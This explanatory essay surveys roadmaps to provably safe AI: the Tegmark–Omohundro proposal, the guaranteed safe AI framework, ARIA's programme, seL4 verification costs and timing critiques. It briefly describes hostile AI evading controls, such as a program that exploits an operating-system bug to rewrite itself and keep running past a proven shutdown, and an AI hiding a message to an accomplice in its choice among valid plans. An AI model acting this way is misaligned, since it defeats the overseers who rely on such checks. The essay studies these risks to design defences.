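# Roadmaps to provably safe AI outside ARIA and the timing they assume

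## What a safety proof consists of and how to read a schedule for one

Provably safe AI is the idea that people should let a powerful AI system act only where a mathematical proof shows that its actions, its code or the hardware it runs on meet a written requirement. Most AI safety work consists of training good behaviour into a model and then testing the result. Supporters of proof want a guarantee that also covers cases nobody thought to test, including those an adversary might seek out. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro published a plan of this kind in September 2023. In May 2024 a larger group proposed a framework consisting of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and named this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". A few nonprofits, chiefly Atlas Computing, work on the tools.

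Computer scientists have known for decades how to prove things about software, but they rarely do it because it takes so much work. Roadmaps to provably safe AI assume that AI will make proofs much easier to produce before it becomes too powerful to control. To judge that assumption, we need to know what a safety proof consists of and which parts take the most work.

### A tank that cannot overflow

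Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement in every case the model of the system allows. A very small system is enough to show how this method works.

A water tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at no more than 2 litres a second while its valve is open, and not at all while it is shut. A controller reads the level every 5 seconds. It shuts the valve if the level is 85 litres or more, and otherwise opens it or keeps it open. The claim is that a tank that starts below 85 litres never overflows.

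An engineer could test this by starting the tank at 10 litres, then at 50, then at 84.9, and watching. Each run covers one starting level and one pattern of inflow, and there are infinitely many of both. A proof covers them all together. Suppose that some check finds the level below 95 litres. There are two cases:

- The reading is 85 or more. The controller shuts the valve, so the level cannot rise before the next check and stays below 95.
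- The reading is below 85. The valve is open for the next 5 seconds, which lets in at most 5 × 2 = 10 litres, so the level again stays below 95.

Either way, the level is also below 95 at the next check, and the same reasoning applies to every later check. The tank starts below 85, so its level never reaches 95, let alone 100.

The *specification* is the precisely written requirement that a proof is about. In this example, it is that the level must never exceed 100 litres. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to what it does, and it consists of the facts about the inflow and the valve. The proof consists of the two cases and the step from each check to the next. A *proof checker* is a small, trusted program that checks whether each step of a proof is valid. Here it would confirm, for example, that 85 + 10 = 95.

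Suppose someone upstream fits a bigger pump and the inflow rises to 4 litres a second. If a check finds 84 litres, the controller leaves the valve open, 20 more litres come in before the next check, and 4 of them overflow. The proof is still valid, but it covers only tanks that fill at 2 litres a second or less, so it no longer applies to this one. Lowering the threshold from 85 to 80 litres would fix the controller, but someone would first have to notice that the inflow had increased.

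The specification can also be wrong. A controller that never opens the valve meets the requirement but supplies no water. Klein et al. (2014) list the same weak points in security proofs for an operating system: a proof can contain a logical error, it can rest on unrealistic assumptions, or the property it establishes can mean something other than what people took it to mean. A proof checker catches logical errors but not the other two problems.

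### Finding a proof and checking one

The only idea the tank proof needed was to use 95 litres as the upper limit. The more obvious limit, 85, fails because a tank at 84 litres can hold 94 five seconds later. Computer scientists call a statement that stays true through every step of a system's operation an *invariant*. Much of the work of verification is finding invariants that are both true and strong enough to be useful.

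*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes proving as a search problem. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about a trillion strings of length 40. If the proof can be split into two halves of length 20 and each half searched for separately, there are only about two million candidates, so a prover that is good at inventing intermediate steps has an enormous advantage. Checking a proof needs no search. The checker goes through the proof once and confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. A checker for Metamath, one of several formal systems for mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

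A sound checker rejects every invalid proof, even from an unreliable or hostile AI prover, so nobody has to trust whoever found the proof. The plans rely heavily on this, for example in proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof the recipient's own machine can check.

In practice people write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The user states definitions and theorems in a formal language and guides the argument, the software fills in routine steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks the result. The check is reliable only if the kernel is correct. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a false theorem, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

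Before anyone can prove anything about a problem in Lean, someone has to write the problem as formal statements. *Autoformalization* does this automatically, starting from ordinary language or existing code. For the tank, a good translation of "it must never overflow" is "at every moment the level is at most 100 litres". A slightly careless one is "at every check the level is at most 100 litres", which leaves out the five seconds between checks. A proof checker would accept a proof of either without flagging that the second is the wrong theorem.

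Translating code carries the same risk. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used existing tools to translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean definitions, and had AI write some of the proofs. Lean's kernel re-checked every one. But other researchers had found that one of the translation tools changed the meaning of some patterns of Rust code, so the team used that tool only for simple functions that it handles reliably. People still chose the specifications and found the difficult invariants.

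### The price of proof by hand

The effort required to do all this without AI is best documented for seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware, and a microkernel is a kernel cut down to the bare minimum. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved in Isabelle that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C always behave as an abstract specification prescribes. They assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler, but the one about the hardware remains. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes that the proof's guarantees no longer hold if a processor is faulty or if an attacker makes it misbehave by overclocking or irradiating it.

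Klein et al. later reported that designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took 20.5 person-years, of which about 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could use and roughly 11 into seL4 itself. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. By comparison, the machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem is about 60,000 lines long, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

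Invariants took up most of this work, including 80% of the effort in the first and larger of the proof's two stages. The tank needed one invariant, while seL4 needed more than 150, most of them interdependent. A typical one states that every link in a certain kind of list points back to the right place. The team had to show that nothing in the kernel disturbs those links, including code that doesn't use the list. For the same reason, small changes could require a lot of new proof work. One optimisation altered less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to re-verify.

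Code and proof together cost $362 a line, or about $3 million in total. An industry rule of thumb puts conventional certification to a high security grade at $1,000 a line, and that certification gives weaker assurance. The 2009 paper gives the rule-of-thumb figure as $10,000, which the 2014 paper corrects as a typo. The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only 8 person-years, including the proof. Proof by hand was therefore reasonable value for a small program that many others depend on.

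Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take 1,100 person-years instead of 11. Splitting a system into *k* independent modules would at best divide the effort by *k*, and real systems can seldom be divided so cleanly. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 as a product of "gargantuan effort" and conclude that proof can protect people from AI only if AI builds such systems quickly and in large numbers. In 2023, they wrote that AI could not yet do this.

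### Dates, conditions and deadlines

A plan that waits for AI can make several kinds of claim about time, and they are easy to confuse. A *stated date* is a calendar date or a number of years. If an engineer promises a proof of the tank controller by 1 March, anyone can check on 2 March whether the promise was kept. A *conditional schedule* starts from an event instead of a date. For example, the engineer might plan to begin once an AI prover can find the invariant, and expect to need a month from then. The engineer cannot be late until such a prover exists. A *deadline* is the date by which the plan must be finished to matter, such as 1 June if the owner will fill the tank that day whether or not the proof is done. For provably safe AI, the deadline is usually a forecast of when very powerful AI will exist, and it usually comes from someone who did not write the plan.

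Tegmark and Omohundro combine several kinds of timing. They expect their approach to be technically feasible "soon", which is too vague to count as a stated date. Several of their steps begin when AI becomes good enough at a particular task. They also quote median forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus that put artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition, which works as a deadline. Atlas Computing, in *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, writes that AI could bring formal verification into widespread use "in years not decades", which rules out some timelines, but not many.

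One can still test a conditional schedule against a deadline by adding the wait for the AI ability to the time needed for the remaining work. If the ability is 3 years away, the remaining work takes 4 years, and very powerful AI is 9 years away, the plan finishes with 2 years to spare. If AI progress runs twice as fast, the ability arrives after 1.5 years and very powerful AI after 4.5. If the remaining work still takes 4 years, the plan then finishes after 5.5 years, a year too late. Faster progress leaves less time between the ability and the deadline, so a great deal depends on whether AI also speeds up the remaining work. It may do so if that work consists of more proofs, but building secure chips or getting governments to agree on rules may go no faster than before.

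One plan in this area does have a budget and fixed dates. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million over four years (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). The original aim was a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in uses such as balancing an electricity grid, and the work fell into three technical areas: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In November 2025 ARIA dropped its £18 million competition for the machine-learning work. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the abilities it was meant to develop now looked likely to arrive soon without it. ARIA moved the money to the tools instead. Ammann's revised programme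 thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), lists two areas, tooling and applications, with cybersecurity as the first application, and dates the programme from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Part of this plan, too, depended on how fast AI improved. But ARIA could move its budget and its director could cancel work, and in January 2028 anyone will be able to check what the £59 million bought. Neither Tegmark and Omohundro's paper nor Atlas Computing's brief contains a budget or an end date.

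## The Tegmark–Omohundro proposal of September 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro plan for an AI that is more capable than any person and is either hostile or working for someone who is. They argue that training an AI to behave well cannot protect people from this, because anyone can take a freely available model and undo the training. By the time they wrote, an anonymous hacker had turned one open model into "Chaos-GPT" and given it the goal of destroying humanity. They therefore propose putting the controls in the machines an AI would need to do harm, such as chips, drones and laboratory equipment. Each machine would act only after checking a proof that the action is allowed, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

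### Machines that check a proof before they act

The general term in the proposal is a *provably compliant system*, which is any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. Such systems have four main building blocks:

- *Proof-carrying code* is software that outputs, on demand, a proof that it meets its specification. George Necula introduced the idea in the late 1990s for modest properties, such as never mistaking one type of data for another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to any property that an AI can prove.
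- *Provably compliant hardware* is a physical device that provably meets a specification. Examples are a lock that opens only to the correct key, a plane that cannot fly into buildings, and a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI) that runs only proof-carrying code.
- A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks an action against a specification before allowing it. It generalises the "smart contracts" of blockchains, which carry out a transaction only if coded conditions hold, to drones, GPUs and chemical synthesis.
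- A *provable meta-contract* controls how people create and change other contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

To illustrate how these fit together, Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that wants to release a lethal virus. The group needs an AI to design the virus, a laboratory to make its DNA, and drones to spread it. Under their plan, the design software would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, and data centres would run only certified AI programs. DNA synthesisers and drones would each require a proof of safety before operating. The attackers would have to defeat every check, and a proof checker would reject an invalid proof even if the AI submitting it could persuade a laboratory technician to help.

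The proposal depends on GPUs that can run only compliant code. A program on such a GPU could no more break the rule than break a law of physics, but the proofs attached to the software no longer protect anyone if someone can bypass the chip's check.

### Three steps, none of them dated

Tegmark and Omohundro set out the path in three steps:

1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Use AI to turn these into proof-carrying code.
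3. Create a global industry standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code with a proof of compliance, to specifications that match the risk.

AI was already doing the first step in 2023, since machine-learned translators and chatbots did better than anything people knew how to program. But their knowledge is stored in neural networks as billions of numbers that nobody can read. The second step extracts that knowledge. AI may write the code and the proof in this step, but not the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people end up deploying will generally not be neural networks, a view they describe as controversial.

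Tegmark and Omohundro compare the third step to drug approval. An AI developer would have to meet an agreed standard before its system could run, just as a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells a drug. But here the chips themselves would enforce the rule, because the law would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check. An operating system could record which proofs it had checked, so each program would need checking only once. The proposal would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

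A month later, the blogger Peter McCluskey (2023) pointed out in *Provably Safe AI* that the first and third steps appear to conflict. Training a new neural network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it, so a GPU that runs only proven code could not train the networks that are supposed to discover the knowledge. McCluskey suggests resolving this by proving that nothing can leave the training run except through the process that checks for safety. That would be a demanding proof about an entire facility, and the restriction would also stop developers from testing an unproven network to find out why its proof had failed.

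In a reply posted under the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Omohundro agreed that the transition to provably safe technology could involve "great hardship and loss of life". His designs for a safe end state require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure. Until they all do, a hostile AI could hide on equipment outside it, and he considers this period the most dangerous.

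### The task left to humans

Tegmark and Omohundro divide writing proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the required algorithms and knowledge, creating the specification, generating code that meets it, and generating the proof. They think AI could often do the first already. In 2023 the two "really hard" tasks were generating the code and the proof, which they assign to AI. They want humans to create the specification, "assisted by AGI" to make sure it leaves nothing out, so that task also relies partly on AI that did not yet exist.

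Tegmark and Omohundro begin with requirements that they think people can already write down, rather than trying to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". One is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Others concern blockchains, encrypted messaging and critical infrastructure, where standards have sometimes been very low. For 15 years, for example, the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. Even partial success would make AI harder to steal or misuse.

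Readers of McCluskey's review doubted that this approach could go much further. One argued that proving a network recognises dogs correctly requires first defining, as a mathematical function of an image's pixels, the probability that it shows a dog. The best definition anyone has is whatever a trained network computes, so the proof would only show that the network matches itself. "Refusal to help terrorists spread harmful viruses" is harder still, since it needs formal definitions of "virus", "terrorist" and "help". Another reader objected that if an AI wrote the specification, people would have to trust that AI, which was the original problem.

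Omohundro replied that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Some apply to almost any program, such as rules against leaking private information, reading memory out of bounds or running forever. For dangerous equipment, the first specifications would be machine-checkable versions of rules that people already follow, such as those of the US Centers for Disease Control for biohazard laboratories. This answer is reasonable for a laboratory door or a DNA synthesiser with a list of forbidden sequences. It is weaker for software that acts on the open internet, because the specification would have to cover every way in which the rest of the internet can break. A critic in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asked how anyone could specify that a program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in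 somebody else's database.

In the same exchange with McCluskey, Omohundro also said that working out which actions to guard against, and by what rules, should be one of humanity's main activities "for the next decade". He did not say that this work, which he and Tegmark left to people, would take ten years, but the phrase is the closest either author came to giving a duration in these exchanges. A decade from October 2023 ends in 2033, after both dates they quote for the arrival of AGI.

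### What "soon" rested on

Tegmark and Omohundro use "soon" for the approach as a whole and for nearly everything that AI is supposed to do. They write that AI will "soon" have the abilities it lacks and that people may "soon" routinely use it to prove things about programs. They attach no number to any of these predictions. The only future years they give are 2027 and 2032, the Metaculus medians for AGI.

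The two years are median forecasts for different questions, which Omohundro labels "Weak AGI" and "AGI with robots" in his May 2023 talk *Provably Safe AGI*. The medians were 2026 and 2031 at the time of the talk, and both were a year later in the paper. In 2026 the Metaculus medians were September 2027 and November 2030, so the deadline has hardly moved in the more than three years since the paper came out.

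Tegmark and Omohundro cite automated theorem proving as evidence that AI would be ready. They write that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and that a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. The two figures do not measure the same thing, so the difference of 26 percentage points is not a reliable measure of progress over those two years.

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, held back about 1,000 of the library's 38,000 theorems as a final test. Their system, GPT-f, proved 56.2% of them, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, report 82.6% for a different set of 1,000 theorems. Their system had the statements of these theorems, but not the proofs, during training. It attempted them repeatedly, learned from each attempt,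 and got credit for any theorem it proved at least once. It proved 72.4% of test theorems it had never seen, and this is the fair figure to compare with GPT-f's 56.2%, a gain of 16 points.

A rise from 21% to 56% to 72% is still fast progress, so the correction does not undo the authors' argument. A bigger problem is that the theorems all had human proofs already and concerned mathematics rather than software, so the figures could not show how close AI was to proving a real program correct.

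### Why cutting a proof in half helps

Tegmark and Omohundro also give a theoretical reason for optimism, which is that splitting a long proof into shorter ones makes it easier to find. With two choices at each step, replacing one 40-step proof with two 20-step proofs cuts the number of candidates from about 1.1 trillion to 2.1 million, a factor of about 524,000.

The saving depends on knowing what statement to aim for at the halfway point. Polu and Sutskever give the small example of proving 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, using the rule that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but the goal doesn't specify B. The proof in the library uses 4 + 1, which leaves two easier statements to prove. A prover that can't predict B has to try one candidate after another and search both halves each time. In the 40-step example, the saving disappears once it has to try about 524,000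 candidates.

Language models help because they can suggest a few plausible steps out of an unlimited number. GPT-f sampled 32 suggestions at each goal and pursued those it scored highest. Lample and colleagues' system also estimates its chance of proving each subgoal and multiplies the estimates, because a proof needs all its parts. If a prover has a 95% chance of proving each of 20 independent subgoals, it has only a 36% chance of proving all 20 on the first attempt. Splitting a proof reduces the computation needed for each search, but the prover still has to be very reliable or try many times.

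Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this method suits programs better than mathematics. Good programmers already divide their code into small functions and have an informal reason why each one works, so an AI could formalize those reasons. Experience with seL4 supports this argument only in part, because its invariants concerned the whole kernel rather than single functions.

Asked in the paper's list of questions whether full automation would take decades, the authors answer that a few years earlier most AI researchers had expected GPT-4's abilities to take decades as well. This is a good reason not to rule out rapid progress, but it cannot tell anyone when to expect it. They acknowledge that AI could not yet do several things the plan needs:

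- verify code fully automatically, at the scale and difficulty that the plan requires;
- write code reliably, since models such as Meta's Code Llama still made mistakes, and write the proof along with it;
- extract what a neural network has learned without people guiding the process by hand.

AI has since begun to do the first two for real software. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes an AI agent from the company Harmonic that fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original.

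### Getting the knowledge out of a neural network

The simplest way to carry out the second step is to ask an AI to write down what it knows as a program. A physicist who can catch a ball can also write equations for its flight, even though nobody can read the equations off the physicist's brain. But humans are the only species that can do this fairly well, and Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need to reach at least the level of AGI before it can turn all its knowledge into code. Their method would then start working only once AGI exists, "when according to some researchers, it will already be too late".

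If the ability that starts the second step arrives at the same time as the deadline, the schedule leaves no time to write the proofs, build the chips or agree on the standard. Faster AI progress does not help, because it brings both dates forward together.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's second route, another AI examines the trained network from outside and works out what algorithm it uses, so the network does not need to understand itself. This is an automated form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs. Interpretability researchers can see every number in a network, while neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that such tools will eventually convert a network's algorithms into verified code.

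Tegmark and Omohundro see no reason why the converted program should be slower or less capable. In their view, neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train. Training can improve a network gradually because a small change to its numbers makes its results slightly better or worse, whereas a small change to a Python program usually breaks it. Once training is over, they argue, this advantage no longer matters, and ordinary software could do the same job.

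In the December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described a small demonstration. Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then analyzed the network and produced Python code for the method the network had learned, which was to go through the digits and carry where necessary. They translated the code into Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data.

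This example includes every part of the second route, but addition is an unusually favourable case because it has a short, exact algorithm and a right answer that everyone agrees on. Recognising a dog has neither, so even if a tool turned a dog-recognising network into readable code, there would be no independent specification to prove the code against. One reader of McCluskey's review also doubted that intuitive reasoning has any simpler form than a mass of numbers linking one concept to another.

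In the December talk, Tegmark answered that most of the trillion or so numbers in a large language model store facts, not algorithms, so researchers might separate the two and prove things only about the small algorithmic part. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, he conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that people can extract grows with the network's intelligence. The second route would then become easier as AI approached the dangerous level, whereas if the conjecture is wrong, a more capable network would just be a larger one to take apart. In 2023 the field was so small that its largest conference fitted into one group photograph, and there was too little evidence to say which was more likely.

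### Is proof the only path?

The argument for the paper's subtitle, *The only path to controllable AGI*, starts from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. Gödel proved in 1929 that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms, meaning in every situation that fits them, can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some situation that fits the axioms violates it. Because even the largest computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that this violation could really happen. They expect that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it, and that a malicious one will then use it.

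Finiteness matters because of Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorems. In a theory rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, some true statements about the infinitely many whole numbers have no proof. Alan Turing similarly showed that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Critics have argued against safety proofs using Turing's result that no general method can decide whether every program stops. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, explains the argument. If a program is harmless while it runs, adding an unsafe line at the end creates a new program that is unsafe exactly if the original stops. Anyone who could decide safety for every program could therefore also decide whether every program stops, which is impossible. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal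 Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replies to this kind of objection that nobody needs to verify every program, because engineers can design systems whose safety is provable and the hardware can block everything else.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, found a related limit on the AI that does the verifying. They call an AI safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and it counts as AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem a human can provably solve. They show that no system can be all three. Their simplest proof uses a program that asks the AI whether the program itself always stops. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever; otherwise it stops at once. A safe AI cannot answer yes, because that answer would be false. The program therefore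 stops, and a person who trusts the AI can prove this, but the AI cannot.

Neither result makes the Tegmark–Omohundro plan unsafe. A chip that runs only proven code would reject some harmless programs, but most people would not notice the loss. The results show, however, that for programs in general the lack of a proof does not imply danger. The "only path" argument depends on inferring danger from the lack of a proof, so it must be restricted to finite systems.

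The argument is correct in principle for a finite system. Suppose the gauge on a water tank reads whole litres from 0 to 100 and the valve is either open or shut. There are 202 combinations, and a computer can follow every transition between them and either find a sequence that leads to an overflow or prove that none exists.

A proof by listing exists for any real computer that is safe, but the list would be too long to write down. Each additional bit of memory doubles the number of states, and 300 bits, enough for about 38 letters of text, have more states than the observable universe has atoms. There may be a much shorter proof based on an invariant, as there was for the tank that cannot overflow, but Gödel's theorem does not guarantee one. When a search for a proof fails, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe but the proof is too long to write out.

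An AI also may not find every violation that exists. Suppose a lock opens to a digital signature several hundred bits long. An attacker without the key could in theory guess the signature, so the statement "nobody without the key can open this lock" is false and cannot be proved. The lock may still be secure, because guessing would take longer than the age of the universe and cryptographers know of no fast shortcut. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on such signatures for their provable contracts. They would have to prove something weaker, such as that an attacker with limited computing power has only a tiny chance of success, and proofs of this kind usually assume that certain mathematical problems are hard.

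The theorem also does not show that the axioms describe the real machine. Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, imagines a program with a valid proof that it will turn itself off within a day. The program exploits a bug in the operating system, rewrites itself and keeps running, because the proof did not model the operating system in enough detail. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a hardware attack that a proof about a chip's logical design would not cover. Someone hides a tiny capacitor in the chip, a rare instruction gradually charges it, and once full it opens a back door.

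Omohundro thinks physics is well enough understood to deal with this. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argued that known laws completely describe everything in ordinary human experience and that engineers have reliable models built on them. A critic replied that the models engineers use come largely from measurement and hold only under particular conditions. The critic added that someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under pressure. Both can be right, because a complete set of fundamental laws is not a usable model of a chip under attack.

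McCluskey thinks the "only path" claim is reasonable if people ask for exactly the safety properties they need and use unlimited computing power to search for proofs. Neither is likely. A safe system may have no proof if the specification is stricter than necessary, and a dangerous system can be proven to meet a specification that is too lax. Tegmark and Omohundro also make a weaker claim, that proof may be the only *guaranteed* way to control AGI. This is much easier to defend, because a guarantee covering every case is nearly the same thing as a proof, but it leaves open whether something less than a guarantee would be enough. Tegmark himself asked for less in the December 2023 talk, where he called for a ban on AGI "without quantitative safety bounds at least" and compared these bounds to the known rates of side effects for drugs.

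### Thirteen problems and what they wait for

Tegmark and Omohundro end their paper with 13 challenge problems for other researchers, but they don't set dates or rank the problems by priority. Six are mainly mathematics and software work, which better AI could speed up directly. Five depend on how well people can model and build physical devices, and two depend on institutions.

| Waits mainly for | Challenge problem | What a solution would provide |
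|---|---|---|
| AI | Automate formal verification | Proofs about programs without human help |
| AI | Verification benchmarks | A large database of correct programs with specifications and proofs |
| AI | Probabilistic program verification | Proofs that the chance of a bad outcome stays below a set limit |
| AI | Quantum formal verification | The same methods for quantum computers |
| AI | Automate mechanistic interpretability | Tools that extract what a network has learned |
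| AI | Interpretability benchmarks | Networks that have learned known algorithms, to test those tools |
| Physics | Framework for provably compliant hardware | Limits on the error in treating a device as a computation |
| Physics | Models of tamper detection | Proof that a device notices every physically possible attack |
| Physics | Provably valid sensors | Known reliability for readings that an enemy may try to fake |
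| Physics | Design for transparency | Hardware in which inspectors can find hidden flaws |
| Physics | Robust networks | Proof that a network survives attacks on some of its devices |
| Politics | Provably compliant governance | Laws and incentives that hold up against very capable AI |
| Politics | Useful applications | Expiry dates, location limits and off-switches for AI |

Some of these could go in more than one group. Better AI would help with a formal model of tamper detection, for example, but somebody would still have to put the sensors in a chip and attack it to find out whether the model is right. A sensor that erases a chip's secret keys at the first sign of tampering also gives attackers an easy way to disable the chip.

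One proposed application, which Tegmark and Omohundro credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, is a GPU that works only while it receives a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A regulator could issue the tokens to approved projects and shut down an AI by withholding them. Much of this requires no AI beyond what existed in 2023. But the chips have to resist tampering, and governments have to agree on who issues the tokens and make manufacturers build the chips. McCluskey gave the overall strategy roughly a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the world coordinated to require it, but found it hard to see how that would happen.

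In the problem they pose on governance, Tegmark and Omohundro write that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can take control of its government. They also note that some people already consider policymakers too close to the technology executives they are supposed to regulate.

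## The guaranteed safe AI framework of May 2024

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024 by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, gave guaranteed safe AI its name. Tegmark and Omohundro were among its 17 authors. The paper keeps the rule that a powerful AI should act only with a certificate of safety, but it accepts weaker certificates. Where nobody can prove that harm is impossible, a limit on its probability is enough. The framework therefore includes the Tegmark–Omohundro plan as one strict version, alongside others that rely more on statistics.

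### How three components give one guarantee

In the framework, a powerful AI only proposes actions, plans or programs and never acts on the world directly. For each proposal, the verifier tries to produce a certificate, which outsiders can audit, that the proposal meets the specification according to the world model. If the verifier fails, the proposal is rejected. This approach doesn't require proving anything about the billions of numbers inside the AI.

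The earlier tank example needed no probabilities because the valve always worked. Suppose instead that each attempt to shut the valve has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and that the controller makes at most ten attempts a day. Nobody could then prove that the tank never overflows. But the tank can overflow only after a failed attempt, so a verifier could prove that the chance of an overflow on any one day is at most 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The specification would set the largest chance the owner will accept.

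For this to work, the world model must be true but needn't be exact. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, makes this distinction in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. Computer scientists call a model a *sound over-approximation* if it allows for everything the real system can do, and perhaps for some things it can't. "At most 2 litres a second" is a sound over-approximation of the tank's inflow. It gives no probability for any rate, so the proof holds even if an enemy picks the worst rate within that limit.

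A model can be too cautious, though. If it allowed for inflows of up to 30 litres a second, five seconds with the valve open could overfill even an empty tank, and only a controller that never opened the valve would pass. A useful model has to cover what can really happen without allowing for so much more that the system can't do its job.

Andrew Dickson had objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that nobody could collect good enough data on starting conditions. Ammann replies that complete starting data matter only for exact predictions. This answers the point about data better than the point about rules, because a limit on a prediction's error is only as reliable as the reasons for believing it. In one of Ammann's own examples, Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot trained entirely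 in a simulation, which used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. The springs were accurate enough for the robot to beat most humans, but nobody had certified how far off they could be.

A hostile AI might also hide a message to an accomplice in a valid answer. If a thousand plans all meet the specification, its choice among them could encode the message. Ammann proposes that the verifier also prove that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. For problems with many correct answers, designers could accept a limit on how much information the choice carries.

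### The three scales

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scale for world models has six levels:

| Level | World model | Did it need AI that did not exist in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model, only assumptions buried in the training data | No |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Not for narrow settings |
| 2 | A learned system that generates many cause-and-effect models, which people can compare with published science | Yes |
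| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have audited in full | Only for large models |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow soundly from the laws of physics | Yes, for almost anything of practical size |
| 5 | No model, because the guarantee covers every possible world | Yes, except for narrow properties |

The tank's model belongs at level 3, since an engineer can read all of it. Level 2 is close to the research programme of Yoshua Bengio, also a co-author, who wants an AI to consider many hypotheses about the world instead of settling on one. In the forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defender pointed out that a guarantee may not require knowing the whole truth. For example, anyone guessing the floor plan of a random building will almost certainly be wrong, but can be nearly sure that it has a door and a roof. A sceptic answered that if all the hypotheses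 come from similar neural networks, they may all share the same mistake, which checking them against each other won't reveal.

The scale for specifications runs from 0, meaning no specification, to 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. The framework doesn't depend on reaching level 7. Ammann expects most specifications to list states that a particular system must avoid, such as a tank holding more than 100 litres. In 2024, people could write many of these by hand, but no AI could reliably work out the full specification of a large old program, let alone write down human values.

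Verifiers have the longest scale, from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Stronger verifiers calculate the probability of harm by a method with a known rate of convergence, so users can tell how close the result is to the true value. Still stronger verifiers produce a formal proof of a limit on that probability, which a proof checker can confirm. In 2024, statistical methods needed no new AI and experts could already write small proofs by hand, but automatic proofs about large systems were not yet possible.

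Level 0 on any scale falls outside the framework, because a guarantee needs stated assumptions, a requirement and verification. A verifier that calculates a probability with known convergence counts even without a formal proof, but ordinary testing doesn't, however thorough it is. A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another, so a perfect proof about a level 1 simulator guarantees safety only in the simulation.

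### How errors in the model add up

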